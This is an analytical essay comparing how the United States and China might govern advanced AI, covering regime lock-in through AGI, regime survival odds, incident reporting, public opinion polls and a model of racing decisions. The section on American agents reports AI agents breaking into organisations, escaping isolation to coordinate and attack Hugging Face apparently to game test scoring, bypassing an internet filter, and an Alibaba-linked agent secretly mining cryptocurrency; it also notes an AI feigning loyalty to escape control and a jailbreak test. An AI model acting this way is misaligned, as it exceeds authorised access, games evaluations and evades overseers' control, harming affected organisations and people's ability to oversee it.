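In *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China*, Johnston (2019) replied that American officials had seldom promised democracy or made it their main aim. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, said that political progress would be gradual at best and "by no means inevitable". That year Clinton listed six areas in which he wanted China to cooperate, including trade, arms control and the environment. Johnston finds that China's support for international rules grew in all of them except human rights, on which he says Washington applied little pressure.

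Johnston is right about the officials' caution, but Clinton did not always share it. He admitted in one speech that trade would not guarantee political reform, but said in the same speech that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". In California a month later, Clinton (2000) spoke of increasing the chances that China would become "more open, more democratic". He was trying to win votes for a trade deal, so he had reason to make the political benefits sound more likely than his advisers thought.

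Chinese society did liberalise to some extent. According to Johnston, surveys show that educated young people in cities, and people with more contact with the outside world, tend to be more liberal and less nationalistic than other Chinese people. Modernisation theory was therefore partly right about what people would want, but weaker on whether the government would act on it. That depends on people having some way to put pressure on the party, which AI could take away.

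Johnston adds that without engagement, the United States might have faced a poorer but more hostile China that did more to help North Korea and Iran get nuclear weapons. A year after his article with Ratner, Campbell warned against assuming that competition could transform China where engagement had failed. The same caution applies to expecting an American lead in AI to bring down the party.

### How AI could preserve a regime

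Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his account of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". The most detailed attempt to fill the gap is *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Regimes have usually changed because leaders died, officials lost faith, citizens rebelled or foreigners invaded. The paper explains how artificial general intelligence could remove these causes:

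1. A regime could store a detailed record of its aims, or an AI that understood them, and keep copies in many places.
2. The AI systems that replaced officials and soldiers would have those aims, and they would not grow old or change their minds as people do.
3. The systems could check each other against the stored originals and restore any that had drifted.
4. With a decisive strategic advantage, the regime would also be safe from foreign armies.

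The third step is standard computer engineering. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its instructions, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. The chance that two or more fail in the same year is about three in a million. If only one fails, the regime can repair it from the other two. However, all three would share any flaw in the original, and comparing them would not reveal it.

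Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such a regime could last for millions of years, assuming people first solve the problem of controlling advanced AI. They do not claim that one is likely to arise.

### The odds of lasting fifty years

A regime could deny several generations any chance to change it without lasting millions of years. If it has the same chance *h* of falling each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is *(1 − h)ⁿ*. Erica Frantz reports in *Authoritarianism* (2018) that dictatorships run by a dominant party have lasted about 26 years on average since the Second World War. This implies that *h* is about 1 in 26, or 3.8%.

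But the Chinese Communist Party took power in a violent revolution, and regimes that begin that way tend to last longer. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way found in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that about 70% of such regimes survived for at least thirty years, which implies an annual risk of collapse of about 1.2%.

| Annual chance of falling | Basis | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
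| 3.8% | Average party-run dictatorship | 14% | 2% |
| 1.2% | Revolutionary regimes | 55% | 30% |
| 0.5% | Invented, to illustrate a regime that AI had made safer | 78% | 61% |

How much AI changes the outlook depends on which past regimes China most resembles. If AI cut the Chinese Communist Party's risk of losing power to 0.5% a year, the party would be more than five times as likely to last another fifty years as the average party-run dictatorship, but less than one and a half times as likely as other revolutionary regimes. The second comparison seems fairer because the party has already ruled for 77 years, and it suggests that China has much of this durability without advanced AI.

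A regime with only a 0.5% chance of falling each year would still almost certainly fall within a thousand years, which is far from permanent lock-in. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk below one in a million.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that more than half of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2010 gave way to another dictatorship. If about half of regime collapses lead to democracy, China's chance of becoming a democracy between 1996 and 2015 was roughly 11% at the lower of these rates and 30% at the higher. Rowen was overconfident, but China's failure to democratise by 2015 is only weak evidence that it never will.

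### Whether secure rulers relax

A party that nobody could remove might feel safe enough to become gentler. If drones could stop any violent uprising as it began, the police would have less reason to arrest people for their opinions.

The Chinese Communist Party did loosen its control a great deal after Mao. Seminar's *Can China become a democracy?* describes how the party gave up mass terror and rigid controls on movement and culture, and turned to "selective repression" of people who openly challenged it. But it did so after decades of disaster, when it needed growth and popular support. It tightened its control again under Xi, when China was richer and stronger than ever. The worst of Stalin's purges likewise came after he had defeated his main rivals, when his police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938.

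This evidence is inconclusive, because Stalin and Xi could never be sure that nobody was plotting against them. A ruler with perfect surveillance and obedient machines might be sure, and no historical case can show how such a ruler would behave.

The Chinese government also controls people for reasons other than fear of losing power. In 2021 it limited people under 18 to three hours of online games a week and told broadcasters to stop showing "effeminate" men. Neither gaming nor effeminate men on television was likely to bring down the party, but officials had views about how young people should live. A more secure government could enforce such views more thoroughly.

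Rulers can also grant a freedom while punishing those who asked for it. Saudi Arabia let women drive in June 2018, but it arrested several women who had campaigned for the change in the weeks before. A locked-in party might likewise allow people pleasant private lives, but they would have no way to object if it changed its mind.

### Confidence in American self-correction

People who trust American democracy to repair itself may be making a mistake similar to Rowen's, because they too are extrapolating from a period when governments needed the cooperation of many people. America's wealth is also less of a guarantee than it appears. The democracies above Przeworski and Limongi's $6,055 threshold went a combined 736 years without a collapse. By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *N* years of observation could still plausibly have an annual risk as high as 3 ÷ *N*.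 For these democracies, that upper limit is 0.4% a year, or about 18% over fifty years.

Rich democracies have accumulated many more years of experience since 1990, which would lower this limit if all had survived. But in 2020 V-Dem reported that Hungary was no longer a democracy, although its income was well above the threshold.

The case for American self-correction is still much stronger than the case for Chinese liberalisation was. Rowen expected the party to give up a monopoly on power, whereas Americans need only keep using institutions they already have, as they did in the 2026 midterms. The danger is that correction could be delayed. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting from about 1900 until the federal government stopped them with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. If a president used AI to make the federal government as secure in power as those state governments were,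 no higher government could step in.

Rowen at least named a score and a year, so anyone could check his prediction. People confident in American self-correction could do the same, for instance by predicting that Congress will pass binding limits on the government's use of AI surveillance before January 2029.

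## Which government would take more care with dangerous AI

A government would have to prevent a loss of control over advanced AI, because no election or change of leader could undo it. Victor Shih, a scholar of Chinese politics in San Diego, has given a reason to doubt that the United States would be more careful than China, which Americans who want their country to lead usually assume. His reason depends on the Chinese Communist Party's desire for power rather than on its good intentions.

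### Brakes for a nervous party

Shih told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that Chinese leaders are very afraid that a foreign enemy or a rival inside the party might use AI to take power from it, so they want a way to stop everything. He cites a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of cybersecurity, who said China could not go all out on AI without developing the brakes at the same time. Shih expects the party to place people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI to halt it if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already has such a person or team, because every major Chinese internet company has one.

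Even someone who completely distrusts the Chinese Communist Party can expect it to defend its own power, and it has accepted large losses to do so. The campaign it began in late 2020 against China's big internet companies cost their shareholders more than $1 trillion. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee also added a principle on preventing loss of control to its national AI safety framework.

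But Shih mainly describes a fear of hostile people. When Patel asked what would make the monitors shut down an AI, Shih gave the example of AI producing Falun Gong material faster than censors could remove it. Someone watching for banned videos might not notice a model copying itself to outside computers. An AI that wanted to escape control would also have good reason to seem loyal, since the party would most like to have a perfectly loyal AI.

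### Bad news in Wuhan

After officials concealed the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a warning system of this kind for disease, a computer network through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began to see a new kind of pneumonia. The New York Times later reported that hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system to avoid passing on bad news. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat, and he died of Covid five weeks later.

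The party had good reason to want an early warning about Covid, and it had paid for a system to provide one. An engineer in a Chinese AI laboratory might face the same pressures as the doctors, especially if reporting a danger would delay a model that the leadership wanted. Once China's leaders accepted that there was an emergency, though, they acted drastically, sealing off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January 2020.

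American employees can take their concerns to a reporter, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Companies have sometimes tried to prevent this. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped these terms after journalists revealed them.

A public warning helps only if somebody then acts on it. Roughly:

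*chance of stopping a dangerous system = P(someone notices) × P(the warning reaches people who can stop it) × P(they stop it)*

Some invented numbers show how two very different systems could do equally badly:

| | Someone notices | The warning gets through | They stop it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory | 60% | 80% | 30% | 14% |
| Chinese laboratory | 50% | 30% | 90% | 14% |

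If these numbers were right, the United States would gain most if its government were more ready to act, and China would gain most if people were not afraid to tell its government the truth.

### Hazard tests of Chinese models

Chinese laboratories have published little evidence that they would notice a danger early. According to Anthropic, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results by last year, and none had published tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

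Anthropic also cites a test in which the US government's CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get around models' training to refuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused requests about such weapons far less often than American frontier models. Users can remove any safeguards from an open-weight model.

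Anthropic competes with these companies, and a laboratory may run tests without publishing them. The jailbreak test also measures how easily customers can misuse a model, and a model that complies with every request might still be easy for its developer to switch off.

Most of this evidence is about companies, but it also reflects the Chinese government's priorities. In its 2024 standard for chatbots, Beijing set a pass mark for refusing forbidden questions. It also told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks. The government could have required serious hazard tests, but it chose to test mainly for content it dislikes. Washington requires no tests before release, since its scheme for examining frontier models is voluntary.

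Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, gives a more hopeful account in its reports on AI safety in China. It found that Chinese researchers published about 26 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the year to mid-2025, up from about 11 a month the year before. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic accepts that more Chinese researchers are worried about AI, but says their concern has not yet led to safety practices as good as American ones.

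Chinese developers sometimes disclose accidents. At the end of 2025, a team linked to Alibaba reported that an AI agent called ROME had, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used some of the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency.

### Other reasons for going slowly

Chinese courts have protected workers whose employers replaced them with AI. These rulings are better evidence that the Communist Party worries about unemployment and unrest than that it is willing to slow AI down. They do reduce AI developers' earnings, because a company that cannot dismiss people saves less by buying AI, but they don't prevent developers from training dangerous models.

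The other is Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also attributes this to its plans for a Chinese chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that wanted less computing power would also have stopped its companies from getting chips in other ways. Yet The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that, before Washington's latest controls, the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. Beijing's refusal of the H200 therefore looks like industrial policy, even if it slows Chinese AI for a while.

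The Chinese government is pushing for rapid adoption of AI. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027. Shih's monitors would have to be ready to stop systems that much of the economy relied on.

China's record is also hard to interpret because China is behind the United States in AI. When American companies encounter a new danger first, Chinese companies get several months' warning. Nobody has seen how the Chinese government would behave if its country's laboratories were ahead and might lose their lead with every pause.

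### American agents in other people's computers

American companies had several serious accidents with AI agents in 2026:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests |
| June | An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face |
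| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot |

OpenAI found no evidence that the model in the Medicare incident had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* mentions that OpenAI's agents also got into several US government websites.

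The attack on Hugging Face was the most alarming. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had believed these agents were isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

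OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice these accidents. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins on 30 July, at least three months after the first one. But both companies eventually told the public, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate.

In August OpenAI said it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

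The companies chose these pauses themselves, so the pauses are weak evidence of how careful the American government would be. If the government took control of the strongest models, officials would make such decisions instead. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a model.

Companies can also change their safety policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This weakens the argument that a national lead gives developers time for safety work. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so it could be two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory and still lack the lead it would need to pause. To use a national lead for safety, American companies would have to slow down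 together, as Amodei proposed in September, or the government would have to make them.

### State laws and a president without brakes

American law on dangerous AI comes mostly from the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. So a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law gives officials a general power to stop a training run.

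In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' first pauses, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The White House Accord, which he signed a few days later, gives nobody the power to stop a company.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, he told Fox News that they both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That is hard to reconcile with his speech in the same city against "globalist regulation", unless he meant that each country should regulate its own companies.

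Other American politicians want much stronger action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump could veto such a law, and most Democrats may not support one. Still, American policy on dangerous AI could change a great deal when Trump's term ends in January 2029, whereas China's depends largely on what Xi and his advisers believe.

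### A hotline without rules

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, neither of whom is an AI specialist. Shih says He Lifeng is well known for a property bubble that filled part of Tianjin with empty office towers.

Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, wrote that the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry kept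 calling the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China said only that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent did not explain how much involvement would be enough, so a general who approved a whole campaign and left each strike to software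 might satisfy his wording. Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer commitment in November 2024, when they agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, and that preparations would again take place under the trade talks. This ties AI safety to a fragile truce, because the AI dialogue could end if the trade talks collapsed. China's commerce ministry says that Washington's new chip rules violate understandings between the presidents, and has threatened countermeasures.

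Nobody has said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after a warning. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Quick warnings would also require companies to know what their systems were doing. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face in July, the company might have needed a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and until then Washington could have truthfully told Beijing that it knew nothing about the attack.

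## What people around the world think of American and Chinese leadership

Pollsters regularly ask people around the world what they think of the American and Chinese governments. Recent surveys consistently show that opinion of the United States has fallen steeply since 2024 and that China is now somewhat more popular. The pollsters did not ask which government people would trust with power that nobody could challenge, though a few surveys included questions about AI.

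### The fall since 2024

Gallup, an American polling company, asks people in more than 130 countries whether they approve of the leadership of several great powers. In 2025, median approval across countries was 36% for China and 31% for the United States, according to *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter). That was China's largest lead in nearly twenty years, but Germany rated higher than both, at 48%.

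The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan institute in Washington, surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. It asked whether they had a favourable opinion of the United States and of China, and whether they had confidence in each country's leader "to do the right thing regarding world affairs". *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States was more popular than China in only six countries: India, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Poland and South Korea. China was more popular in 25 (Pew Research Center, 2026), and the two were roughly even in the other five.

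The Democracy Perception Index subtracts the share of people with a negative view of a country from the share with a positive view. Its 2026 edition surveyed about 94,000 people in 98 countries (Aris, 2026, *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China*). A former head of NATO started the foundation that publishes the index, so the foundation has no obvious reason to favor China.

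| Survey | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, approval of leadership | 39% (2024) to 31% (2025) | 32% (2024) to 36% (2025) |
| Pew, favourable view | 54% (2024) to 36% (2026) | 33% (2024) to 46% (2026) |
| Pew, confidence in the leader | Biden 47% (2024), Trump 21% (2026) | Xi 19% (2024) to 31% (2026) |
| Democracy Perception Index, net view | +22 (2024) to −16 (2026) | +14 (2025) to +7 (2026) |

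The Pew rows are medians for the 20 countries Pew has surveyed every year. The index figures come from ScienceBlog (2025) and Free Malaysia Today's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump* (2026).

Yanzhong Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the Pew results reflect American decline more than a Chinese surge (Huang, *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*). That is true, but only by a modest margin. In Pew's 20 countries, the United States lost 18 points and China gained 13, so China's improvement accounts for about two-fifths of the change in the gap. The Democracy Perception Index fits Huang's reading better, since China's score there fell by half in a year and its lead over the United States still grew. *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that a newer survey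 found trust falling in both countries' leadership.

### Differences by region and income

Schulman and colleagues publish figures for each country, from which it is easy to work out medians for groups of countries:

| Countries in the 2026 Pew survey | Favourable to the United States | Favourable to China |
|---|---|---|
| Europe (10) | 31% | 43% |
| Latin America (6) | 46% | 55% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (4) | 63% | 70% |
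| Asia-Pacific (12) | 35% | 63% |
| High-income (17) | 34% | 39% |
| Middle-income (17) | 44% | 61% |

The United States and China are both more popular in poorer countries than in rich ones, and China's lead is much larger in the poorer ones. The Asian median covers a wide range of opinion, from Pakistan, where 90% of people view China favourably, to Japan, where 11% do.

Counting every country equally also exaggerates China's lead, because Sri Lanka then gets the same weight as India. China is about 12 points ahead in a simple average of the 36 countries, but about 4 points ahead when they are weighted by population. The lead shrinks because more than a third of the people in those countries live in India, where 45% view the United States favourably and 23% view China favourably.

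America has lost the most support among its allies. Approval of its leadership in NATO countries fell by 14 points in 2025, to 21%, according to Gallup's *US Leadership Approval*. In Germany it fell by 39 points, more than anywhere else, but in Israel it rose by 13 points, to 76%.

### Choosing a bloc

In November 2025, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, polled 25,949 people in 21 countries on which bloc they would want their country to join if it had to choose between an American one and a Chinese one. This came closer to measuring which country people would rather live with, even if they disliked both. ECFR's *How Trump is making China great again* reports that about half of South Africans chose China, although a majority had chosen the United States in September 2023. Most Indians and Brazilians still preferred the American bloc, even after a year of steep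 American tariffs.

Many people would rather not choose between the United States and China. Majorities in Brazil, South Africa, Turkey and Russia told the ECFR that their country could realistically have good relations with both. Gallup's data also show few firm loyalties. Ray and colleagues found that the two powers' net approval differed by less than 30 points in 70% of countries, and that both had negative net approval in 45%. An AI hegemon would take away the option these people seem to like best, playing one great power off against the other.

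Fewer Europeans now see the United States as an ally, but they have not embraced China. The share who call the United States an ally fell from 22% in November 2024 to 16% a year later, and to about one in ten by mid-2026, according to DW. In the November 2025 poll, 45% called China a "necessary partner", as International Business Times UK reports. People can say this about a country they trade with without wanting to take orders from it.

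### Trust in each government on AI

Pew asked about AI directly in early 2025, in a survey of the United States and 24 other countries. The question was how far people trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. The medians in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) were:

| | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
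| China | 27% | 60% |

Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that a median of 55% of people trusted their own country on AI. Trust in China was lowest in Japan, at 7%, while people in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia were more likely to trust China than not. In 19 countries, younger adults trusted China more than older adults did. In Spain, 54% of those under 35 trusted it, compared with 21% of those over 50.

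So the United States led China by 10 points on AI while it was still the more popular country. No later survey seems to have repeated the question, but Pew found that people's answers depended heavily on whether they liked the country. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China the figures were 55% and 21%. A rough update is then:

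*change in trust = change in favourable share × gap in trust between the two groups*

In Pew's 20 countries, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell by 12 points between 2025 and 2026, while the share with a favourable view of China rose by 8. If the Turkish gaps were typical, trust in the United States on AI would have fallen by about 5 points and trust in China would have risen by about 3, cutting the American lead from 10 points to about 2. Turkey may not be typical, and people who like the United States less because of tariffs could still think it would regulate AI well. But it would be rash to assume the 2025 lead still exists.

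The closest thing to a newer survey asked about AI models rather than governments. Public First, a London consultancy, questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and published the results in June 2026. People trusted models from their own country most, then Japan's, with America's just behind, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Many strongly trusted Chinese models and many strongly distrusted them. Japan does not make the best models, so respondents were probably judging countries they liked rather than software they had used.

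*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in 11 of the 15 countries polled, including Britain, France and Canada, thought China led in AI, although tests of frontier models put American ones months ahead. Americans in the same poll mostly said the United States was the dominant AI power. Yet when Pew asked Americans in late June which country was more advanced in developing AI, they chose China by three to one, and a third said they weren't sure (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*). The two surveys were only a few weeks apart, so their opposite results probably mean that many respondents had no firm opinion before they were asked.

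### Americans on their own government

In April 2026, 34% of Americans approved of Trump's performance, according to a Pew survey of 5,103 adults reported in ThePrint's *Fewer Americans say Trump’s mentally sharp or keeps promises* (2026). In a Marist poll the same month, 62% said his decisions had weakened America's role in the world.

Americans are also doubtful about their government's handling of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's figure was 81%. Pew's 2025 survey found more trust, with 44% of Americans trusting their country to regulate AI effectively, including 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats. Some respondents were presumably rating the president, so the partisan gap might well reverse under a Democratic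 one.

### What Chinese respondents can safely say

When pollsters ask Chinese people directly whether they support the Communist Party or the government, more than 90% usually say yes. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested how far fear explains this in a 2024 article in *The China Quarterly*. They used list experiments, which let people answer without revealing their opinion on any one statement. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% agree with the sensitive one.

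When asked this way, between 50 and 70% of respondents supported the party. Carter, Carter and Schick consider even that an upper limit, because some respondents may not have trusted the method to protect them.

Censorship, as well as fear, can affect survey answers. Democracy Without Borders, discussing the Democracy Perception Index, points out that favourable answers in countries with restricted media may reflect what the state lets people hear. Anonymity would not solve this, because a person who has never read about the camps in Xinjiang can sincerely approve of the government that built them. The ECFR warns that respondents in China may have felt constrained, and its sample there came only from Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Gallup lists Hong Kong among the places most aligned with China, but answers there are also hard to interpret because criticising Beijing has been risky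 since the 2020 security law.

The American figure of 34% measures approval of one president, whom voters can replace, and many of the people who disapprove of him are strongly attached to the constitution. Comparing it with the Chinese figure of 50 to 70% therefore doesn't show that the Chinese are happier with their system.

### Different fears behind similar scores

Low ratings of the two governments can reflect different worries. In the 2026 Pew survey, a median of 39% said the American government respected its people's personal freedoms, while 26% said this of the Chinese government. The American figure has dropped sharply. In Sweden, for example, it fell from 61% in 2021 to 27%. But in 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said the United States interfered in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45% for China. People in these countries were also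 more likely to call China a reliable partner than the United States, by 69% to 49%.

These answers match the dispute over whether foreigners should worry more about an autocratic government or an aggressive one. Many people apparently think China treats its own citizens worse and America meddles more abroad. Someone in Kenya or Peru who thinks this could reasonably rate the two about equally today but fear one much more as a hegemon. Which one they fear more would depend on whether they expect a hegemon to treat them as it now treats foreigners or as it now treats its own citizens.

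People can also feel more strongly about one country than the other. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks Australians how much they trust various countries "to act responsibly in the world". In its *2026 Report*, similar shares trusted the United States (31%) and China (28%). But 38% did not trust the United States at all, compared with 29% for China, and more people had a great deal of trust in the United States than in China. Australians seem to mostly agree that China is somewhat untrustworthy but disagree strongly about the United States.

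### Rating a president or forecasting a hegemon

Much of this opinion is about Donald Trump. The median correlation between people's confidence in the American president and their view of his country rose from 0.31 in 2017, during Trump's first term, to 0.55 in 2026, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one, according to The Korea Times' *'Dislike Trump, dislike US'* (2026). Squaring these numbers shows that the share of the variation in one opinion that the other can account for statistically rose from about 10% to 30%. In 2017, 71% of South Koreans who distrusted Trump still liked the United States, but now 68% of those who distrust him dislike it.

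The same correlation for Xi and China rose from 0.35 to 0.51. But China has had one leader since 2013, so it is hard to separate opinions of Xi from opinions of the Chinese system in a survey. Gallup's rating of American leadership has ranged from 30% to 49% under four presidents since Bush's second term, and it may recover after January 2029. So today's ratings are of some use in judging an American lead that becomes decisive in 2028, but of very little use for one that becomes decisive in 2035.

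Respondents also haven't seen either country with anything like decisive AI power. A Spaniard who views China favorably may be thinking of its cheap electric cars. It would be more useful to ask people which government they would prefer if nobody could remove it or refuse its demands, and to let them answer "neither". Surveys should also measure how strong any preference is, since a slight one would justify little extra risk.

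People have a claim to be heard even if they are bad at forecasting. Some political philosophers hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. By that principle, a Brazilian has as good a claim as an American to help decide whether there should be an AI hegemon at all. Polls are a poor substitute for taking part in the decision, because people answer in seconds and nobody has to act on the result. Polls also miss some of the people with the most at stake. No pollster can safely ask Uyghurs how they feel about Chinese rule, and we can't infer their views from Pakistan's 90%.

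## Why strategists reach opposite conclusions

Two advisers who both want America rather than China to lead in AI can still disagree about whether America should race. A simple model shows that a small difference between them can produce this disagreement. The model's numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

### Two strategists who both prefer America

In this example, an open political order, in which people can still correct their government's mistakes, scores 1. Entrenched but tolerable rule scores 0.3, and loss of control scores 0.

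Strategist A sees a 90% chance that people keep control of advanced AI. If they do, A expects an open order with 80% probability under an American lead and 10% under a Chinese one. Strategist B agrees about China but sees only a 40% chance of keeping control, and a 40% chance of an open order under America. The value of either country's lead is then:

*value = P(control) × [P(open) + 0.3 × (1 − P(open))]*

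For A, the term in square brackets is 0.86 for America and 0.37 for China. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.77 and 0.33. B's values are 0.23 for America and 0.15 for China, so both strategists prefer America.

Now suppose that racing would raise America's chance of leading from 70% to 90% but cut the chance of keeping control by ten percentage points. For A:

*without racing: 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.37) = 0.64*

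*with racing: 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.37) = 0.65*

The same sum for B falls from 0.21 to 0.17, so racing hurts B while helping A slightly. The results differ because losing ten points removes a ninth of A's chance of keeping control but a quarter of B's, and B also gains less from an American lead. A should race only if racing lowers the chance of keeping control by less than about 11 points, and B only if it lowers that chance by less than about 3.

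A and B are far apart on control, but much smaller differences would be enough to reverse A's advice:

| A's beliefs (illustrative) | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.642 | 0.649 |
| Chance of keeping control 80%, not 90% | 0.570 | 0.568 |
| Chance of an open order under America 65%, not 80% | 0.576 | 0.573 |
| Entrenched rule worth 0.4, not 0.3 | 0.679 | 0.670 |

These margins are tiny, so A should not be very confident either way. A would learn most from better evidence on how much a race harms safety. If racing reduced control by five points instead of ten, A's score would rise from 0.64 to 0.69. A would then gain more from racing than if A decided that a Chinese lead could never produce an open order. B would still lose a little by racing.

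### Different fears

Strategists can dispute the scores as much as the probabilities. Suppose B thought entrenched rule would be cruel and worse than losing control, and scored it at −0.5. Racing would then raise B's total from −0.01 to 0.02, so B would race even though racing made an already likely loss of control even more likely.

American security officials also disagree about what to fear. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between April and July, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. When asked to name the three greatest threats AI poses to national security, 72% included hostile uses such as AI-enabled biological weapons, and 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but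 the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. B's implied 60% is well inside that range, and A's 10% is just below it.

However, AI could operate outside human control without causing the disaster that scores 0 in the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were arguably outside OpenAI's control for a few days. Only 26% of the practitioners put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people by 2050 at 10% or more. Two advisers could therefore both say "33%" and mean very different things.

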